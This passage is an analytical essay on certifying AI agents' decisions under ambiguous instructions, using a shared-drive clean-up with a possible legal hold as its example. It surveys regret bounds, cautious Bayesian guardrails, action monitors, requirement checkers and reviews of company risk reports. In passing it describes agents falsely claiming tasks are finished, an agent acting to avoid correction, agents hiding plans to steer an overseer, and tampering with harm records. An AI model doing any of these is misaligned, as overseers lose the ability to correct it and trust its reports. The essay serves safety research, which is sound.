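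Letting the agent start work and telling it the true reward later is not always enough. In an example from Turner, the agent's first move commits it to one of two branches, and which branch has the better outcome depends on the reward. Whichever branch the agent takes, there is a reward under which it loses everything that was at stake, even if a supervisor corrects it immediately afterwards. One branch leaves more options open, but taking it does not lower the agent's worst-case regret.

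The payroll reading creates the same problem on the shared drive. Deleting tonight may destroy evidence, waiting may stop the payroll, and an answer tomorrow would come too late to prevent either. The traps that rule out low regret for a learner have the same structure.

Low regret becomes possible if the agent's early actions are reversible and someone can correct it. Suppose the agent stays where it can return to its starting point within s steps, and after t steps the supervisor can give it any other policy. Its largest proportional regret is then at most

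1 − γ^(t+s)

where the discount factor γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one's. With γ at 0.99, a correction after five steps and a return that takes two limit the regret to about 7 per cent. If the correction and return take 100 steps in total, the limit is 63 per cent. Turner calls the assumption of perfect correction optimistic, since an agent may act to avoid it. He concludes that worst-case regret is too strict a standard for environments with irreversible choices. Elsewhere in the thesis, his agent maximises its average performance over the plausible objectives. An overseer without probabilities can still look for a reversible plan, such as moving the unopened files to a spare disk.

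### Dropping readings that the evidence makes unlikely

An overseer can also narrow the set by dropping the readings that the evidence makes very improbable. This requires a probability for each reading, and an overseer who has those could average over the readings instead. But averaging requires all the important probabilities to be roughly right, while taking the worst case over the likelier readings only requires the true reading to be probable enough to stay in the set.

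*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies this idea to an idealised agent. The agent's hypotheses describe how the world responds to its actions and what earns reward, and they can include anything a computer program could simulate. After each observation, the agent updates the hypotheses' probabilities, then selects hypotheses from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It applies maximin to the selected hypotheses. If the three readings have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the agent drops the legal-hold reading when β is 0.9 and keeps it when β is 0.95.

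The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might earn much more than the agent can guarantee on its own. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks the mentor approaches zero. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

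The main safety result concerns an event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true hypothesis. The constant c is the initial probability of a second hypothesis, divided by w. This second hypothesis matches the truth until E happens, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no evidence can favour the truth over it, so with a high enough β it stays in the set. Any plan that leads to E then has a guarantee of 0, and the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. Nobody needs to list E or even know how to describe it.

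The set may have to be very wide. If w is 1 per cent and c is one in a thousand, β must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the chance of causing E below 1 per cent. An initial period in which the mentor makes every decision can raise w. The result also assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses and that actual rewards never fall to 0. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a large class of hypotheses.

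The theorem also does not cover "deleting a file under legal hold" if nothing in the agent's record of actions and observations reveals the hold. An event in the theorem is a set of histories, so that record has to determine whether the event has happened. The theorem does cover "deleting a file", but the protection against it ends as soon as the mentor deletes one.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar set to block individual actions. A hypothesis stays in the set if its current probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every likelier hypothesis. Suppose α is below δ times the initial probability of the true hypothesis. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

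P(harm under the true hypothesis) ≤ max over the hypotheses kept of P(harm under that hypothesis)

The overseer blocks any action for which the right-hand side exceeds a chosen limit.

If the readings have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, an α of 0.1 drops the legal hold from the set. If harm means destroying evidence, the estimated risk of deletion is then zero and the agent may go ahead. But if the legal hold had an initial probability of 0.05 and the overseer wants the bound to be valid with 90 per cent probability, α must be below 0.005. The legal hold then stays in the set and the overseer blocks deletion. This limit on α depends on the initial probability of the true reading, which the overseer doesn't know, so they should set α for the least probable reading they are unwilling to ignore.

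Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a reward is too high. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined each arm's average reward. Over 10,000 runs of up to 25 pulls each, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the bandit often exploded. Intermediate values of α performed much like a guardrail based on the average probability of harm, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

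The theorem gives little support to those middling settings, because with 1,024 equally likely strings at the start, it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding. The limit on risk also applies to each action separately, so a 10 per cent risk on every pull adds up to a 93 per cent chance of an explosion over 25 pulls.

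A wide set can also guard against unreliable records. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. They fit the evidence equally well until the recording first fails, so a small enough α keeps both. If tampering with the records counts as harm, the agent can then avoid the first instance of tampering. On the shared drive, this could stop an agent from treating a lack of complaints as proof that a deletion was harmless.

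Whichever rule the overseer uses, they should decide how wide to make the set of readings before seeing which plans pass. Liu and colleagues instead chose their correlation parameter based on the results it gave.

### A wider set for higher stakes

The chosen width can determine a decision even when the evidence stays the same. In an example from *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013), an agent has eaten four berries, all of them good, and must decide whether to eat another. A good berry is worth 10 and a bad one −30. At 99 per cent confidence, the chance that the berry is good lies between 35 and 100 per cent, and maximality permits both eating and refusing. At 75 per cent confidence, the range narrows to between 75 and 100 per cent, and maximality permits only eating.

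Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the set should be wider when the stakes are higher, because a more important decision requires more confidence in the probability judgements behind it. Hill (2022) represents confidence by a nested family of sets of probability distributions. A small set reflects everything the person believes, including hunches, while a larger set reflects only the judgements they would stake more on. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends this approach as a guide for policy decisions under severe uncertainty.

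Suppose the overseer has a hunch that the chance of a legal hold is between 5 and 10 per cent, but is confident only that it is between 5 and 30 per cent. Reading 2 has a probability of 15 per cent, and reading 1 has the rest. For a drive of test files, the overseer can rely on the hunch. Under Γ-maximin, deletion is then the better choice, because its lowest expected value is 71.5, against 61.5 for compressing. For a drive of signed contracts, the overseer should use the wider range. Compressing is then better, with a lowest expected value of 47.5 against 35.5 for deletion.

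If every value on the second drive were a hundred times as large, Γ-maximin without Hill's proposal would treat the two drives alike, and so would averaging, maximin and minimax regret, because multiplying all the values by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Hill's proposal gives the overseer a reason to be more careful on the second drive, even when the agent can't ask anyone.

However, *Evidential Reasoning in a Network Usage Prediction Testbed* (2013) reports a small experiment in which using a lower confidence level for larger stakes gave better results. A program decided whether to accept lotteries based on predictions of network use. Its ratio of gains to losses was 5.3 when it lowered the confidence level for larger lotteries, compared with 4.0 and 4.8 at two fixed levels. The comparison covered only 40 queries, and refusing a large lottery meant giving up a large gain. The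 result gives little reason to be less cautious about an irreversible loss, but it does show that caution means giving up larger gains as the stakes rise.

Applying Hill's rule raises two further problems. A wider set is not always safer, since adding the payroll reading made maximin switch to deletion. The overseer also has to know the stakes in advance. Someone who hasn't thought of legal holds will see a routine clean-up, judge the stakes low, and use the narrow set.

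### Readings nobody thought of

In most practical systems, a reading that nobody considered has zero probability, and no evidence can raise it. The bound from Bengio and colleagues fails in that case. Cohen and Hutter avoid the problem by starting with almost every hypothesis a computer could represent, but this also makes their agent impossible to run on a realistic task.

A worst case over an incomplete list of readings can be more misleading than an average over the same list. An average doesn't guarantee a result for any particular reading, but a guarantee of "at least 60" for compressing sounds as if it covers every possible reading, even if the list leaves out the legal hold.

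One argument for using the worst case is that a plan that suits several different readings may also suit some that nobody listed, as happened with the table-laying robot. This is less likely when the unlisted reading differs from the listed ones as much as the legal hold does.

An overseer can protect against some omissions by adding a catch-all reading, a crude version of Cohen and Hutter's second hypothesis. Under this reading, any permanent loss of information is a disaster for some unknown reason. Deleting unopened files and emptying the bins would each score −100, and the other plans 0. A minimum acceptable score of 0 rules out both of those plans, even if nobody has mentioned a legal hold. However, the agent may never do useful work that is irreversible unless a person approves it. The catch-all also does not count harm from waiting, so it would not have revealed the payroll problem.

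The overseer can estimate how often their lists are incomplete. They could take past requests whose meaning later became clear, have someone who doesn't know the outcome list the possible readings, and count how often the true one is missing. If it is missing in 3 cases out of 100, the main premise of guarantees based on such lists will be false about 3 per cent of the time. Even if it is never missing in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be almost 3 per cent. The estimate will be too low if the company's records leave out misreadings that come to light much later.

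## What a certificate should state

A certificate is the overseer's statement that a plan or an agent meets a named criterion under named assumptions. "Compressing is safe" is too vague to count as one, since nobody can tell which readings the overseer considered or what would prove the claim wrong.

### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known proposal for certifying AI systems comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They build a safety guarantee from three parts:

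- A world model predicts what the agent's actions will do. For each situation and action it gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A safety specification gives each policy a score between 0 and 1, relative to the world model.
- A verifier calculates that score or puts bounds on it. The system passes if the result lies in a range that somebody has declared acceptable.

On the shared drive, the world model would cover what each command does to the files, and the specification could be the probability that the agent destroys no evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for a person to check. Ad hoc testing is level 1. They consider testing alone inadequate for dangerous systems because testers can miss a failure and results may not hold when conditions change.

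The definition allows a single specification, a set of them or a distribution over them, because one adequate specification is hard to write. But the formal version in the appendix contains only one, so an overseer with a set must combine its members into one score. Judging plans by their lowest score across the set can favour removing duplicates, judging by largest regret can favour compressing, and judging by average score can favour deleting. Three verifiers using these different rules could therefore each produce a valid proof and approve a different plan.

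For uncertainty about people's behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can list everything a person might do. The verifier must then check the specification against each possibility, which gives a worst-case guarantee. They also allow for a faulty world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 per cent and 100 steps, that is about 90 per cent. If the overseer's lists also omit the true reading in 3 cases out of 100, the figure falls to about 87 per cent, however good the proof.

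Later work has supplied parts of this framework. Yoshua Bengio, one of the framework's co-authors, helped develop the bound on harm across plausible hypotheses, and other researchers built checks for narrower rules in 2026. None of this work provides the specification at the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, which would encode everything people might want in every context.

### A floor, then regret

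One of their examples is a self-driving car with two specifications. The full one applies in the situations its designers planned for, and a smaller core one applies everywhere else. An overseer with several readings can make a similar division between what must hold under all of them and what is merely desirable. This gives a two-stage certificate:

1. Set a floor f, which is the minimum acceptable score, and keep only the plans with min u(x, r) ≥ f over all readings r.
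2. Among those plans, choose the one with the smallest largest regret, or the one with the highest expected value if the probabilities have a basis.

On the shared drive, a floor of 0 removes deleting and archiving, and compressing wins the second stage. The certificate could state its largest regret as either 10 or 30, depending on whether the overseer compares it with the plans that remain or with all six:

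| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all six plans | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Best plan that passes the floor | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Compress old projects | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Lost because of the floor | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Lost among the plans that pass | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The baseline for choosing a plan should be the plans that pass the floor, because otherwise a forbidden plan could still affect the choice. For example, sealed storage fails the floor, but if its score of 120 under reading 3 stayed in the calculation, removing duplicates would replace compressing as the chosen plan.

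All six plans are usually the right baseline for deciding whether to ask a question. Deletion fails the floor only because of reading 3, so if the overseer learned that reading 1 was correct, deletion would pass and score 100. An answer is therefore worth up to 30 points, and an overseer who looked only at the figure of 10 would ask too rarely. However, if the company forbids its agents to delete or archive regardless of what the manager meant, no answer could lift that ban, and 10 is the correct figure.

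A certificate that gives only the regret among the remaining plans can be misleading, because a stricter floor makes that figure look better:

| Floor | Plan chosen | Largest regret among plans that pass | Largest regret against all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| −80 | Compress | 30 | 30 |
| −30 | Compress | 30 | 30 |
| 0 | Compress | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | Remove duplicates and empty the bins | 5 | 80 |
| 10 | Remove duplicates | 0 | 90 |

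At a floor of 10 the certificate could truthfully report no regret at all, for a plan that may fall 90 points short.

If the overseer has probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for the readings, the second stage can use expected value. Compressing then scores 65, and the forbidden deletion scores 80.5. The floor lowers the expected score by 15.5 points but removes a one-in-twenty chance of destroying evidence. A plan's expected value doesn't depend on the other plans, so the overseer doesn't need to choose a baseline.

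The floor still needs a zero point. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default level and another action would have led to a better outcome. Whether a plan passes therefore depends on the default. Under the payroll reading, doing nothing scored −100 and deleting scored 50. If the default is a working payroll, waiting is harmful, and no plan in the table passes a floor of 0 under all four readings. If the default is whatever happens without the agent, compressing passes, but the payroll still stops. The first default is better here because it makes the emergency visible. The overseer should then withhold the certificate and refer the decision to a person, since refusing to act is also unsafe.

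### Rules whose terms may not apply

A floor such as "never destroy a file under legal hold" is precise, but the agent may not know which files are under hold. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such cases. Before the agent carries out each action, the monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action breaks a rule, and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a set limit.

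In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A has a 90 per cent chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20 per cent chance, and the removal tool fails 10 per cent of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2 per cent. If the tool instead fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, the chance is 10 + 20 = 30 per cent, the highest that the three figures allow. With a limit of 30 per cent, the monitor blocks the message, while a monitor that assumed independence would let it through.

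The bound is a worst case over a credal set, which here contains every joint distribution that fits the known probabilities. The work needed to calculate it exactly grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts, and prove that the result is never below the true maximum.

They tested this on recorded sequences of agent commands, with limits of 20, 50 and 80 per cent. These are the results on one benchmark, Intercode:

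| Method | Unsafe actions blocked, at the three limits | Blocked actions that were unsafe, at the three limits |
|---|---|---|
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' bound | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Simulation assuming independence | 60%, 70%, 64% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Yes-or-no cut-off for each fact | 72%, 70%, 94% | 99%, 100%, 97% |

On a second agent benchmark, ATBench, the new method again blocked every unsafe action, and at least 98 per cent of the actions it blocked were unsafe. Each check took about a fifth of a second on Intercode and about a third of a second on ATBench.

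These scores are less impressive than they look. An action counts as unsafe when the exact worst-case probability exceeds the limit, so the proof already guarantees that the method blocks every unsafe action. The researchers also generated the underlying probabilities at random. The tests show that the fast calculation stays close to the exact one, but they don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent.

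The bound also becomes useless on long tasks if nobody knows how the facts are related. Suppose each file the agent plans to delete has a 0.1 per cent chance of being under hold. The worst-case chance of destroying evidence is 5 per cent for 50 files and 100 per cent for 1,000. If a single hold would cover all the files or none, the chance is 0.1 per cent in both cases. A certificate with such a bound should therefore state what the overseer assumed about how the facts are related.

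### Requirements that stay advisory

*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecHarness, a system that treats ambiguity very differently. It addresses the problem of agents declaring a task finished when it isn't. On 87 tasks, seven models satisfied between 79.6 and 86.4 per cent of the requirements in their instructions, but claimed to have finished far more tasks than they had completed correctly.

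SpecHarness takes that decision away from the agent. It turns the instructions into a list of requirements and makes a requirement mandatory only if the text is specific and a tested program can check it. Ambiguous, subjective or conflicting requirements remain advisory, so they guide the agent but cannot stop it from finishing. The agent can finish only when every mandatory requirement has passed its check.

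The average share of tasks completed correctly rose from 61.1 to 73.1 per cent. The share of runs that ended with a wrongly accepted result fell from 32.8 to 12.8 per cent. Some of this improvement comes from feedback and chances to repair mistakes, which the ordinary agents did not receive. Of the 164 remaining failures across the seven models, 35 involved requirements that SpecHarness did not enforce.

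Leaving ambiguous requirements advisory keeps the guarantee accurate, because it covers only what a program can check. It also avoids blocking work over a vague request to keep the folders tidy. But "keep anything the company might need" is vague too, and breaking that rule could destroy evidence. The clarity of a requirement is a poor guide to how much harm a violation would do. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' approach is safer when the harm is irreversible, if someone can turn the requirement into a rule and estimate the probabilities. Otherwise, the overseer could substitute a stricter rule that a program can check, such as "delete nothing without written clearance from the legal department".

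Neither method determines which reading the manager meant. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that the rule is known and only the facts are uncertain, while SpecHarness works from the materials the agent can see, which may not mention the legal hold.

Certificates also need an expiry rule like the one in SpecHarness. Li and colleagues ran 248 trials in which they changed a file or setting after a check passed. Without the rule, the system would have accepted the outdated result every time. With it, the system cancelled every affected result and repeated the checks. A certificate for compressing the drive should likewise lapse if the company receives a new legal hold the next morning.

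### An agent that hides plans

The overseer may also depend on the agent for the list of plans. An agent can manipulate regret by adding plans, and it can also leave out plans it dislikes. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) studies a principal, such as a company's headquarters, that must approve or reject an agent's proposals. The principal can judge any project it sees but does not know what else was available, and hidden projects count towards its regret.

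Suppose project A is worth 1 to the agent and 1/2 to the principal, while project B is worth 0 to the agent and 1 to the principal. If the principal always approves A, the agent hides B and the regret is 1/2. If the principal always rejects A, the regret is also 1/2 whenever A is the only project. When the agent may propose just one project, no rule can guarantee a regret below 1/2. The principal can guarantee a regret of at most 1/2 by approving only projects worth at least 1/2 to the principal, and all of those.

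If the agent may propose several projects and the principal may choose at random, the guaranteed regret falls to 1/4. The principal approves A with probability 1/2 if the agent proposes it alone, and chooses A or B with equal probability if the agent proposes both. The agent's expected payoff is 1/2 either way, so it gains nothing by hiding B. More generally, the principal always approves a lone project worth at least 3/4 to the principal, and below that the probability of approval falls with the project's value. Two proposals, the agent's favourite and the principal's, are enough to achieve this result.

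An overseer who won't randomise decisions about irreversible actions can't use this improvement. Without randomisation, the lowest guaranteed regret remains 1/2 however many projects the agent proposes. The model assumes that no project is worse for the principal than rejection, so the overseer would need to apply a floor before using either rule.

The overseer also has to keep to the threshold, which works by rejecting some plans that would do a little good. If an agent expects the overseer to accept a plan below the threshold when there is no better option, it has a reason to withhold better plans. A certificate should therefore state who drew up the list of plans and whether the threshold was fixed in advance.

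### A certificate for the shared drive

An overseer who approves compressing could issue a certificate like this one, with illustrative details:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Plan | Compress old projects on this drive |
| Readings | Delete unopened files, archive old projects, or remove only duplicates because of a legal hold |
| Source of the readings | The manager and the legal department; past lists omitted the true reading in 3 cases out of 100 |
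| Floor | 0 under every reading, where 0 means leaving a working drive alone |
| Second criterion | Smallest largest regret among the plans that pass: 10, or 30 against all six |
| Plans compared | Six, listed by the IT department |
| Scale | Set by the manager; the choice stays the same if losses and gains under reading 3 are up to five times as large |
| Facts assumed | Compression loses no data; no failures in 100 trials on copies, so the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent |
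| Expiry | When anyone imposes or lifts a legal hold, or changes the compression software |

The entry for the scale shows why the overseer should repeat earlier calculations after applying the floor. With deleting and archiving still on the list, compressing remained the minimax-regret choice until the values under reading 3 were multiplied by eight. Once the floor removes those two plans, emptying the bins falls at most 50 points short of the best remaining plan, instead of 80, so it replaces compressing at a factor of five.

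If the certificate covers many drives, it should state whether the floor applies to each one or to the total. An agent that compressed 99 drives and destroyed evidence on the hundredth could easily pass a floor on the total.

### Certificates that rest on judgement

AI companies' own statements about safety look quite different. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses claims graded in words to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. For example, it concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, based on four supporting claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several lines of evidence can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they don't share the same weakness. The report also claims that the company has considered the right threats, which serves the same purpose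 as the premise that the true reading is on the list.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

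A named threshold does not end such disagreements if people have to judge whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the risk of AI speeding up AI research, using much more confidential data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

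Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or falsify. But she adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. The shared-drive certificate depends on a short list of readings and a table of values. Nobody has an equivalent table for the hidden aims of a frontier model, and inventing one would make the certificate more precise without making it more reliable.

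Companies could still adopt the entries that don't need such a table, including the expiry rule. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, so their agreement gives little support for rating a more capable successor "low".
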